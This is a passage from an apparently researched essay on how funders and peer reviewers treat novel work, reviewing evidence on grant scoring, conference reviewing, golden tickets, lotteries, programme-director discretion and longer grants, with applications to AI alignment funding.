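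Gehrmann gave an example of useful work being overlooked. In a recent test, AI models had to pick the better of two translations, and the test's creators concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods. They hadn't tried any existing machine translation metrics. Gehrmann ran one that was three years old and far smaller than the models in the test. It beat the two best models on English-to-Chinese translation, though it did worse on Chinese-to-English. If researchers can overlook useful work on the task they are studying, we can't count on distant fields to recognise a novel alignment paper.

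Citations may be a worse measure of value in alignment research than in other fields. Companies use training from human feedback to make their products more helpful as well as safer, so papers on it would attract many citations even if the method did nothing to control more capable systems. Papers on problems that won't arise for years don't have this commercial audience.

Unlike Wang and Uzzi, alignment funders have records of the proposals they rejected. AISI could score the applications to its Alignment Project for novelty based on their text, then find out five years later what became of all the projects, including those that went ahead without its funding and those that never produced a paper.

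## Whether peer review marks down novel work

The novel papers that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied appeared in less prominent journals than comparable papers, and one possible reason is that reviewers dislike novelty. Many scientists suspect grant panels of the same bias. Reviewers' tendency to score unfamiliar or risky work below its eventual worth is usually called peer-review conservatism.

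People who complain about conservatism in peer review often treat three claims as one: that reviewers give novel work lower scores, that the work deserves better, and that good novel work goes unfunded as a result. Reviewers may score novel proposals lower because most of them really are weaker. They may also undervalue good novel proposals without doing much harm, if a programme manager overrules the scores or another funder pays for the work. Someone who wants funders to favour novelty needs evidence for all three claims, but most studies address only one.

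### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested the claim about scores in a real grant competition. An American medical school had invited ideas for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals with the applicants' names removed. The reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

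A librarian tagged the proposals with medical subject headings. The team measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its heading pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. For example, a proposal with 12 headings has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, its novelty would be one in six.

The team estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the authors' publication records, the subject and features of the text. The penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have wanted some new ideas but not too many.

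The evidence is thinner than one would expect from 2,130 scores. Boudreau's team could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. It had the necessary background data only for some applicants from the school itself, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly fifty proposals, perhaps ten of them in the most novel fifth. The team also could not rule out that very novel proposals were worse on average. It found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, although one would expect more disagreement if reviewers could see that a project might either fail or do very well.

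The evidence about expertise is firmer because reviewers were assigned at random. The reviewers whose specialty was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, probably because they noticed more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores would have moved them by an average of about 32 places. In a small field like alignment, an applicant's score may therefore depend a good deal on whether one of the few specialists happens to review the proposal.

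Two European studies described by Ke and colleagues looked at applicants' earlier work instead of their proposals. In a Swiss study, Ayoubi and colleagues (2021) found that scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and were less likely to win a grant. In a study of the European Research Council, Veugelers and colleagues (2022) found that applicants with a history of risky research did worse, including those with highly cited papers. According to Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, that penalty arose mainly in the first round, when panel members had only a short project description and a CV. Weak applicants probably don't fully explain the result, since highly cited ones did worse too, but a good past paper doesn't prove that the next proposal was good.

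### When reviewers see each other's scores

Panels usually discuss proposals, and discussion could introduce a bias that the reviewers don't have individually. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane and colleagues (2022) asked 369 reviewers to score 97 medical proposals in two competitions, one with a top score of 8 and the other 9. The researchers then showed most reviewers made-up scores, presented as coming from other experts, and let them revise their own.

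Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut their score by 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. Some reviewers also explained their decisions, and those who had seen low scores paid more attention to a proposal's weaknesses.

Part of the gap may come from the study's design, because reviewers who had given very high scores could only be shown lower ones, and vice versa. When Lane's team looked only at middling scores, where reviewers could be shown either higher or lower ones, reviewers cut their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the team compared decisions by the same reviewer. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

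It is also unclear how much this harms novel work, since Lane's team didn't measure novelty. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 7 and 3. If they see each other's scores and react as the full sample did, their scores will move to about 6.2 and 3.5, which lowers the average by about 0.15 points. That could matter for a proposal near the funding cutoff. But it would hurt novel proposals more than others only if reviewers disagreed more about them, and Boudreau's reviewers didn't.

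Risk may divide reviewers more than novelty does. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) had reviewers score proposals based on mock comments, and found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores better than its strengths did. Scores also varied more for riskier proposals.

### Researchers who change direction

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tried to separate risk from novelty. They examined 103,164 funding periods of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. Researchers can apply for renewal when a period ends, and about 45% of these grants were renewed.

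Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers that each grant produced to measure its risk in four ways. One measure was whether the researcher had changed direction, based on the share of subject-heading pairs that had not appeared in their work over the previous five years. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, adjusting for the researcher's age, record and institution, among other things.

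| Measure of risk | How much less often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Papers that set a new direction for later research | 11.1 percentage points |
| A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| A change of direction by the researcher | 6.9 percentage points |
| Topics that no other grantee in the area was studying | 4.0 percentage points |

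Novel grants, whose papers used pairs of headings that had only recently entered the literature, did better at renewal, by about as much as risky grants did worse. An alignment researcher who moves from one new agenda to another may therefore be penalized more for moving than for the newness of the ideas.

The penalty for changing direction applied even when the original proposal had announced the change and NIH had approved it. New investigators were generally penalized more for risk, while members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to be penalized less, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. If this carries over to alignment, an unusual choice hurts an unknown applicant more than a famous one.

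Azoulay and Greenblatt also looked for signs that the penalty was too large. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones later produced work that patents cited more often, as one would expect if NIH held risky grants to a higher standard. But a few great successes could also raise the average for risky grants, even if NIH treated every borderline case fairly. For the measure based on the gap between a grant's papers, the advantage reversed after adjustment for earlier productivity.

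The data can't show why a grant ended. Some researchers may not have applied for renewal, and those who had moved on may have had less reason to apply. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay proposed a better test. NIH could use its own records of all applications, including unsuccessful ones, to see whether the penalty appears the first time someone applies.

### Journals that prefer novelty

The best contrary evidence comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including *Cell*, one of the most prestigious in biology, and 47 journals in the physical sciences. Like Uzzi's team, they measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual the pairs of journals in its reference list were.

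The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the sample, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also accepted manuscripts with mostly conventional references 19.9 points more often than the least conventional ones, so the manuscripts with the best chance combined mostly conventional references with some unusual pairs. *Cell*, however, preferred less conventional work.

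Editors, who can depart from reviewers' advice, accounted for most of the preference for novelty. Across the sample, reviewers recommended novel and conventional manuscripts about equally often, and they disagreed no more about the novel ones. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

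Missing papers might have exaggerated the preference. To measure novelty, Teplitskiy's team needed a published version of each manuscript, and they couldn't find one for about half of those that *Cell* had rejected. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel manuscripts and 20 of 100 conventional ones. If 50 of the rejected novel papers are never published, but only 30 of the rejected conventional ones, the remaining sample will show acceptance rates of 40% for novel work and 29% for conventional work. The team did compare submitted with published versions for 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts and got consistent results, but those manuscripts had all been published somewhere.

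The disagreement between journals and grant panels may be real. Teplitskiy's team pointed to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who like surprising ideas favour them in finished papers but reject them in proposals. Suppose a reviewer thinks a surprising claim has a 10% chance of being true and a conventional one has an 80% chance. Evidence that is twenty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would raise those chances to 69% and 99%. The surprising paper would change the reviewer's mind much more, so it is more interesting to publish. But a reviewer judging the proposal has no results yet, so the estimate is still 10%.

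This would also explain why novel proposals scored badly in Boudreau's competition for new ideas but well in NIH renewals, where reviewers could see several years of results. If so, reviewers who give novel proposals low scores are not misjudging their chances of success, though a hits-based funder might still want to back some of those proposals.

### What review scores predict

If reviewers recognise the most valuable proposals, grants with better scores should produce better results. Li and Agha (2015) tested this on 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, in a paper reproduced as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. NIH ranks applications by percentile, with low numbers for the best. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. It was also associated with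 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so reviewers were not simply rewarding steady, dull work. These figures compare applicants with similar publication records, careers and institutions, so reviewers had learned something from the proposals themselves.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-examined the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. A grant with above-average citations had a better score than one with below-average citations 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in results. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports a similar test by Lauer and colleagues (2015) on 6,873 grants from NIH's heart institute, in which scores picked out the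 grants that led to a top-tenth paper 52% of the time.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations. But the standard deviation was 574, so that difference explains less than 1% of the variation. Following the scores will therefore help somewhat when a funder is choosing thousands of grants, but hardly at all when it is choosing between two good proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* similarly reports that scores are informative about the top 2% of applications but carry almost no information between 2% and 20%, where the funding line usually falls.

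### Why funded grants can't settle the question

Like all these NIH studies, Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, used funded grants. They used machine learning to compare the summaries of 170,000 American grants with those of earlier grants, and counted citations to the 920,000 papers that resulted. At the National Science Foundation, the expected number of citations per paper was about 47 higher for a completely novel grant than for a completely conventional one. At NIH, it was about 17 higher. The most novel tenth of grants also produced as many papers as the others, which is evidence against the fear that novel projects often produce nothing.

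But this result would appear whether reviewers were excellent or badly biased. A panel might receive 100 novel proposals and fund ten, all of which turn out well. If the other 90 were worthless, the panel chose perfectly, but if 30 of them were just as good, it missed three-quarters of the good proposals. The ten funded grants look the same in both cases, and they might even have done better because the panel was unfairly strict.

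Studying only funded grants also makes review scores look less useful than they are. Reviewers may be good at spotting hopeless proposals, but those proposals are rejected, and nobody can measure what they would have achieved with funding. Li and Agha acknowledged that they couldn't directly test whether NIH rejects promising work, but they thought it unlikely because better scores went with better results among funded grants.

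A few studies have followed work that reviewers rejected or would normally have rejected. Haining Wang notes that when extra public money briefly let the heart institute fund 165 grants it would normally have rejected, they had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 that had qualified. That suggests that there are good proposals just below the funding cutoff, but it isn't evidence that there are novel ones. Journals can follow their rejected papers more easily. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) found that 243 of the 331 papers their journal rejected appeared elsewhere and attracted fewer citations than the ones it accepted. The accepted papers may have been cited more partly because they appeared in a better journal.

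### Machine-learning conferences

Much alignment research goes through machine-learning conferences. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how consistent their reviewing is by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, that share would have been more than three-quarters. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and the organisers estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again.

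Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This matches the NIH evidence that scores are least informative near the funding cutoff. An alignment researcher or funder can therefore learn little from a single NeurIPS rejection.

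An inconsistent review process need not be biased against novelty. A committee that chose at random would be very inconsistent but would treat novel papers like any others. Reviewers' scores from an inconsistent process can also still be informative about rejected papers. Haining Wang ranked 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024 by their average reviewer score, and the highest-ranked papers later received more citations than a random draw from the same pool. However, that test counted citations over only two years, which was too short for the most novel papers in Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's data to catch up.

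Some reviewers are also starting to have AI write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were entirely AI-written. An earlier analysis of ICLR's 2024 reviews, *The AI Review Lottery*, found that reviews written with AI help tended to give higher scores than other reviews of the same paper. Higher scores for every paper would not help novel papers compete for a fixed number of places. AI use would matter more if language models judged unfamiliar ideas differently from people, which neither analysis tested.

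None of the studies described here separates alignment papers from the rest, so they don't show whether reviewers mark down novel alignment work. A researcher could test this with ICLR's public reviews, which include those of rejected papers, by picking out the alignment submissions, scoring their novelty from the text and seeing how reviewers treated them. For now, Gross and Bergstrom's model gives some reason to expect that reviewers treat novelty differently in different kinds of alignment research. A team with a new way to detect deception in language models can run it and show a sceptical reviewer the results. A theorist with a new idea for controlling superhuman systems may have no comparable evidence even after finishing the paper, so reviewers may go on judging it as they would a proposal.

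## Whether other selection rules find what panels miss

If panels do turn down good novel work, a funder who wants to fund it has to find it among a much larger number of proposals that mostly deserved rejection. The rule that has attracted the most interest is the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer advance a proposal the others would reject. Its supporters think averaging scores loses information, because a reviewer who loves a proposal when the others don't may have understood something they missed. But that reviewer may also be generous, careless or attached to the approach, and in that case averaging protects the funder.

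American agencies are close to trying golden tickets. The National Science Foundation described one in 2023, and its budget request for 2027 proposes trials. The think tank IFP has also urged agencies to run pilots. Until recently, though, nobody had compared choosing by a lone reviewer's enthusiasm with other ways of filling the same number of places.

### A test on rejected papers

In September 2026 Haining Wang compared selection rules using the public reviewer scores of the 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined that the conference had extra places each year equal to 10% of the papers it accepted, or 686 in all. Wang then examined which rejected papers each rule would have chosen and how often other researchers later cited them.

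Suppose there is one extra place and four rejected papers, each scored from 1 to 10 by four reviewers. These scores are invented.

| Paper | Scores | Mean | Highest score | Gap between top two scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 5 | **5.75** | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 7, 4, 4, 4 | 4.75 | 7 | **3** | 1.69 |
| C | 7, 7, 6, 1 | 5.25 | 7 | 0 | **6.19** |
| D | 8, 7, 3, 3 | 5.25 | **8** | 1 | 5.19 |

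Ranking by the panel mean picks A, which no reviewer loves or hates. Ranking by the highest score picks D. Ranking by variance, which measures disagreement in either direction, picks C, where one harsh reviewer disagrees with three friendly ones. Only one reviewer is enthusiastic about B, the sort of paper a golden ticket is meant to save. Wang looked for such papers by measuring the gap between the two highest scores, after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers. A lottery would give each paper a one in four chance.

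Wang measured a paper's success by its citation percentile among all submissions from its year, counting citations over two years. The next table gives each rule's average gain over a lottery, in percentile points, with 95% intervals. It also covers a smaller budget of 1%, or roughly 70 places.

| Rule | Extra places equal to 10% of acceptances | Extra places equal to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) | +10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) |
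| Highest score | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) | +9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) |
| Variance | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) | +0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) |
| Lone enthusiast | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) | +3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) |

At the larger budget, ranking by a lone enthusiast did no better than the lottery and 7.75 points worse than ranking by the panel mean. The highest score seems to have worked only because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too. Its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

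Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same mean score. In each pair, one paper had a supporter, meaning at least one reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance, and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the paper with a supporter did 0.17 percentile points better on citations, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 2.8. Wang found no clear evidence that a supporter predicts more citations once the average score is known, though a small effect is still possible. Such supporters are common, with about 62% of the rejected papers and 22% of the unfunded proposals in a set of Swiss grant applications having at least one.

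It is harder to explain why ranking by variance beat the lone-enthusiast rule by about three points, although it didn't clearly beat the lottery. One possible explanation is that variance also favours papers like C, and a lone critic may be wrong more often than a lone enthusiast is right. Wang treats the finding as exploratory, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

### What the test could miss

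Wang couldn't find citation records for 30% of the rejected papers. The missing share is small through 2021 but reaches 39–45% in each year from 2022 to 2024. Of the 686 papers that the lone-enthusiast rule selected, 231 had no record. If those 231 did as well as the average rejected paper from their year, the rule still doesn't beat the lottery. They would have to do about 18 percentile points better than that average for the rule to beat the lottery by five points. That is possible if lone enthusiasts are especially good at spotting strong papers among those with no record, but nothing suggests that they are.

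A bigger limitation is that nobody in the data used a golden ticket. A reviewer with one ticket has to choose among several papers and knows things a score doesn't record, such as how confident they are or why they think the other reviewers are wrong. ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for each paper, so Wang couldn't work out which paper each reviewer would have chosen. The scores may also include changes reviewers made after discussion.

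The largest limit is that an average of percentiles barely reflects the rare, very important papers that supporters of golden tickets hope to catch. Suppose a golden ticket replaced seven middling papers among the 686 with seven of the most cited papers of their year. Each replacement would add about 50 percentile points, so the average would rise by 7 × 50 / 686, or about half a point, much too little for Wang's test to detect. Yet a hits-based funder might think those seven papers justified the whole programme.

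A rejected paper can also succeed without the extra place, because its authors can revise and resubmit it. Papers with high average scores probably have the best chance of getting in somewhere else. Wang's ranking therefore identifies papers that will do well, which are not always the ones that most need help. The difference matters more for grants because a rejected project, unlike a rejected paper, may never start.

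Open calls for proposals are the part of alignment funding most like ICLR. The British government's Alignment Project is one, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs another through its AI Safety Fund. The fund gave 11 grantees more than $5 million after several requests for proposals, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If AISI found money for six more of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, Wang's result is a reason to take the six highest-scoring runners-up before trying anything more elaborate, though it gives no reason to think that the runners-up include the most novel work.

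### Villum's decisive vote

The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used a real golden ticket since 2017. Its Villum Experiment scheme gives up to 2 million kroner (about $300,000) for up to two years to unusual ideas in science and technology. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* describes a panel of 21 scientists with no connection to Danish research, three of whom read each application. Each panellist may cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. It makes about 50 grants a year, so these votes could settle up to 40% of them.

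The scheme differs from an ordinary panel in ways that matter as much as the vote. According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), the panellists never meet, so they can't talk one another out of supporting a proposal. On the review form, they give an idea credit if it is unlikely to suit conventional programmes. They don't know who the applicants are. The foundation checks CVs only after the panel has ranked the proposals, and only to see that the applicant works in roughly the right field. When it described the scheme, it had never disqualified anyone at that stage.

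An applicant with one striking idea and several earlier failures would do better under this rule than under almost any other. Anonymity keeps the track record out of the decision, and the decisive vote means the applicant has to persuade only one reader. The rule would be harder to copy in alignment, where so few people work on some problems that a reviewer might recognise an applicant from the idea.

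Whether the scheme finds better work is unknown. Wang reports that Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to study how the scheme's grantees thought about risk. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, found that grantees contrasted the scheme, unprompted, with mainstream grants, which felt more intrusive. It is good that researchers enjoy the freedom, but winners of any generous grant might say the same. The foundation could answer part of the question by comparing the proposals that won through a decisive vote with those that won on their average score. It knows which are which, and the comparison would use real votes, which Wang's study did not.

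Inviting unusual ideas can also attract more applications than a panel can easily review. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that the foundation split the scheme's call into two stages because the number of applications threatened to waste applicants' time and overload the panel.

### Drawing lots

A partial lottery is a random draw among proposals that have already passed a quality check. One argument for it is that funding depends heavily on which reviewers a proposal happens to get. Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated redrawing the reviewers for 2,705 Australian grant applications, and 59% of the 620 that had won funding sometimes lost with different reviewers. If luck already decides so many cases, a funder might as well use an explicit lottery and save the effort of ranking.

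New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a ballot in one of its schemes, and applicants to that scheme favoured the ballot by about two to one. Heyard and colleagues (2022) proposed a narrower version for the Swiss National Science Foundation, which would fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly worst, and draw lots only among those near the funding line, where the scores are too uncertain to rank them.

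The philosopher Shahar Avin (2019) sets out the argument that a lottery protects unconventional work. Reviewers who dislike unfamiliar ideas can rank a sound but strange proposal at the bottom of the acceptable group, but a lottery within that group ignores the ranking. Suppose 40 proposals pass a quality check and there is money for 20. If ten novel proposals rank 31st to 40th, funding by rank would support none of them, while a lottery would support five on average.

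The lottery can't help the ten novel proposals if reviewers dislike them enough to put them all below the quality bar. It also replaces some proposals near the top of the list with others near the bottom, which makes the funded set worse on average if the ranking is informative. Wang's results suggest that the ranking can be informative, since ranking by the panel mean beat the lottery at every budget tested. But that lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the hopeless ones, so it probably did worse than a lottery among good proposals would.

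Lotteries can save applicants time even if they don't select better work. Schweiger and colleagues report that writing a single proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. At success rates of 10–25%, applicants together spend between 100 and 500 working days for each funded project. In a lottery where proposals only have to clear a bar to enter the draw, applicants have less reason to polish them.

The other is that a lottery lets a funder learn from its rejections. The winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so a later comparison would show what the money achieved. AISI could have funded its best 40 proposals outright and drawn lots among the other 61 on the shortlist for the last 20 places. Five years later, it could have compared the 20 winners with the 41 losers. Groups that small would reveal only a large difference, but AISI and other funders could pool their results. None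 of the alignment funders described so far draws lots.

### Letting one person choose

Some agencies, including the American energy research agency ARPA-E, ask reviewers for scores but let one official ignore them. ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for about three years, and each designs a programme, collects outside reviews and recommends which proposals to fund. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the scores, which the agency keeps, to compare the directors' choices with those a ranking by score would have produced.

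One study covered 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which the agency's directors selected 31%. About 55% of the completed projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. The directors did take the scores into account. Each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

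ARPA-E's directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had given a low score. Among proposals with the same average score, they were more likely to choose those that reviewers had called "creative". Their choices were related to reviewers' ratings of a proposal's technical merit and likely impact, but had little or no relationship to ratings of the applicant's qualifications.

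Goldstein and Kearney looked at 165 projects, worth $393 million, that had finished by the end of 2015. The low-scoring projects that directors had rescued were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest such as private investment. But the comparison is imprecise. The margin of error for publications is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so there could be a real difference. Projects with at least one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. The study also couldn't follow the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, which might have done better than the ones they chose. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

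ARPA-E's directors favoured proposals with a champion, and their choices held up, but they weren't following a formula. They read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and they sometimes discounted a reviewer who was far from the subject or known to be harsh. This may explain the apparent inconsistency between this result and Wang's, since an expert may learn much more from the reasons for a lone high score than from the score itself.

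Discretion worked less well in a prestigious postdoctoral programme at the US National Institutes of Health, where staff could depart from the reviewers' recommendations. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, by Ginther and Heggeness, found that those recommendations predicted who would go on to an independent research career better than staff discretion did. Choosing a young scientist may call for different knowledge from choosing a battery design, and an ARPA-E director is a specialist who has spent months defining the problem.

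Alignment's nearest equivalent to a programme director is a regrantor such as Neel Nanda, a working expert with a budget and no committee. But Manifund's regrantors choose without outside reviews, so nobody can count how often their choices differ from those a panel would have made. They also hear about projects mainly through people they know, while ARPA-E's directors choose from an open competition. A funder could run an open call, pay for brief reviews, and let a regrantor pick from the full list. This would cost more, but the funder would later know whether the regrantor's judgement had added anything.

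### Finding a champion

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure that can fund an organisation only one recommender favours. It expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Recommenders (twelve in 2025) estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn and the other funders decide how much money each recommender will control. A computer program then takes the recommenders in turn and gives the next $1,000 from each one's share to the organisation where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, until the money runs out.

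This can give a very different result from averaging a panel's scores. Suppose one of six judges thinks a strange theoretical project is the best application of the year, and the other five think it worthless. At the Long-Term Future Fund, that might mean one score of 5 and five scores of 0, an average of 0.83, well below the fund's 2.9 threshold. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that one judge's share of the budget would go to the project first.

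Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a recommender in 2021 and 2024, confirms in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that finding a champion is mostly what matters. In the 2024 round, one simulated recommender represented the average of all the rankings, so the panel mean still had a little influence.

In principle this should suit unusual applicants, but Mowshowitz describes pressures against them. After the 2021 round he published *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, and he recalls warning then that the process rewarded organisations for asking for large sums and for telling a legible story that tied them to credible people and hid any downside risk. In 2024 many applicants did just that, and some asked for far more than they had ever spent.

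His account explains why champions can favour work that is easy to assess, even though each is free to back anything. He had well over 100 organisations to assess, and about $1 million depended on his choices. He read most applications only once. He felt most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as a trusted person vouching for the project or excellent work that he could verify himself. He asks himself whether this favours insiders and answers, "Oh, hell yes." An applicant with a striking idea and a weak record has neither signal, and can't win over a champion who has no time to understand the idea.

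The problem persisted in the 2026 round. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that they thought they had read none of the applications in full, and that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. There were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of them, and that a shorter application form would attract more careless submissions.

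Applicants now need a champion both before and during the main round. Beforehand, people called speculation granters can quickly give them money from budgets of their own, and by 2024 the fund generally considered only applicants who had received at least $10,000 this way. If the recommenders later think well of a grant, the fund refills the granter's budget. This gives granters a reason to be careful, but also a reason to guess what recommenders will like. A granter who backs a project that no recommender understands is left with less money to give, even if the project is good.

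Mowshowitz tried to correct for all this. He rewarded modest requests and gave more weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to assess. He put less weight on large grants to METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, because its good work was widely known. These corrections depended on one recommender's judgement, and the fund chooses its recommenders afresh each round. Applicants can also read his post, as they evidently read the earlier one, and may learn to make modest requests and present themselves as hard to assess.

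### Supporting people for longer

Golden tickets, lotteries and programme directors all change who gets a grant. Another approach changes the grant's terms, giving researchers several years, few fixed goals and permission to fail. The best evidence for this approach is Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), which Wang calls the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work.

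"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health. At the time, HHMI appointed people for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. The government grants were shorter, tied to a described project, and hard to renew after a failure. The study estimated that HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

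Part of the gain in top papers comes from writing more papers. If a scientist would otherwise have published 100 papers, two of them in the top 1%, HHMI support would mean about 139 papers, 3.9 of them in the top 1%. That is 96% more top papers, but the chance that any one paper is in the top 1% rises by only about 40%, from 2% to about 2.8%.

The study has a selection problem, because HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random. Its judges look for people about to do outstanding work, and they may see signs of it that don't appear in a publication record. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices, but they could match only on what they could measure. Besides freedom, HHMI offers more money and prestige, either of which could attract citations. Longer grants may not be enough by themselves to make researchers take more risks. In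 the study that found a penalty for risky records at the European Research Council, senior researchers who won the Council's long, generous grants did not clearly take more risks afterwards.

Little alignment funding resembles HHMI's. Manifund's regrants average about $15,000, which pays for a few months at most. PIBBSS's two-year posts come closer, as would the three-year stipends that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wanted for newcomers. Mowshowitz complains that organisations are under constant pressure to justify themselves when they return for money, and that a very large success earns them little extra. He mentions retroactive funding, in which donors pay for a success after it happens, as a remedy, but says that few have been willing to do it on the necessary scale. A researcher without savings would also still need someone to fund the years before the success.

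HHMI tolerated failure from scientists it had chosen for their outstanding work. Their results show what established scientists can do with more freedom, but an alignment funder can't infer from this that the same freedom would help an applicant whose earlier ideas failed.

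## What a weak track record predicts

Suppose 1% of one person's ideas are good and 20% of another's are. A reviewer recognises 80% of good ideas and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. The reviewer would approve 8 good ideas and 99 bad ones out of 1,000 from the first person, so an approved idea has about a 7% chance of being good. The reviewer would approve 160 good ideas and 80 bad ones out of 1,000 from the second person, which raises the chance to 67%.

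These chances depend heavily on how often the reviewer approves bad ideas. In the first row of the table, the reviewer approves 80% of good and bad ideas alike, so approval doesn't help distinguish between them.

| Share of bad ideas the reviewer approves | Chance an approved idea is good, first person | Chance an approved idea is good, second person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 7% | 67% |
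| 1% | 45% | 95% |

With no real check, the second person's approved ideas are twenty times as likely to be good as the first person's, but with the strict check they are only about twice as likely. A track record therefore matters most where ideas are hard to check, which fits Alexander's advice to suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth idea of someone whose first ninety-nine were stupid.

Researchers whose ideas are hard to check don't build a clear record. Even when the results are clear, a short record is weak evidence. Someone whose ideas are good 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing five times in a row, and someone whose ideas are good 20% of the time still has a 33% chance. If a funder starts out thinking an applicant is equally likely to be either kind of person, then after five failures the funder should think there is about a 26% chance that the applicant is the better kind.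 After twenty failures, that chance should be about 1%.

This reasoning assumes that people's success rates differ and stay much the same over time. Researchers who study scientific careers have tested both assumptions.

### Luck and ability

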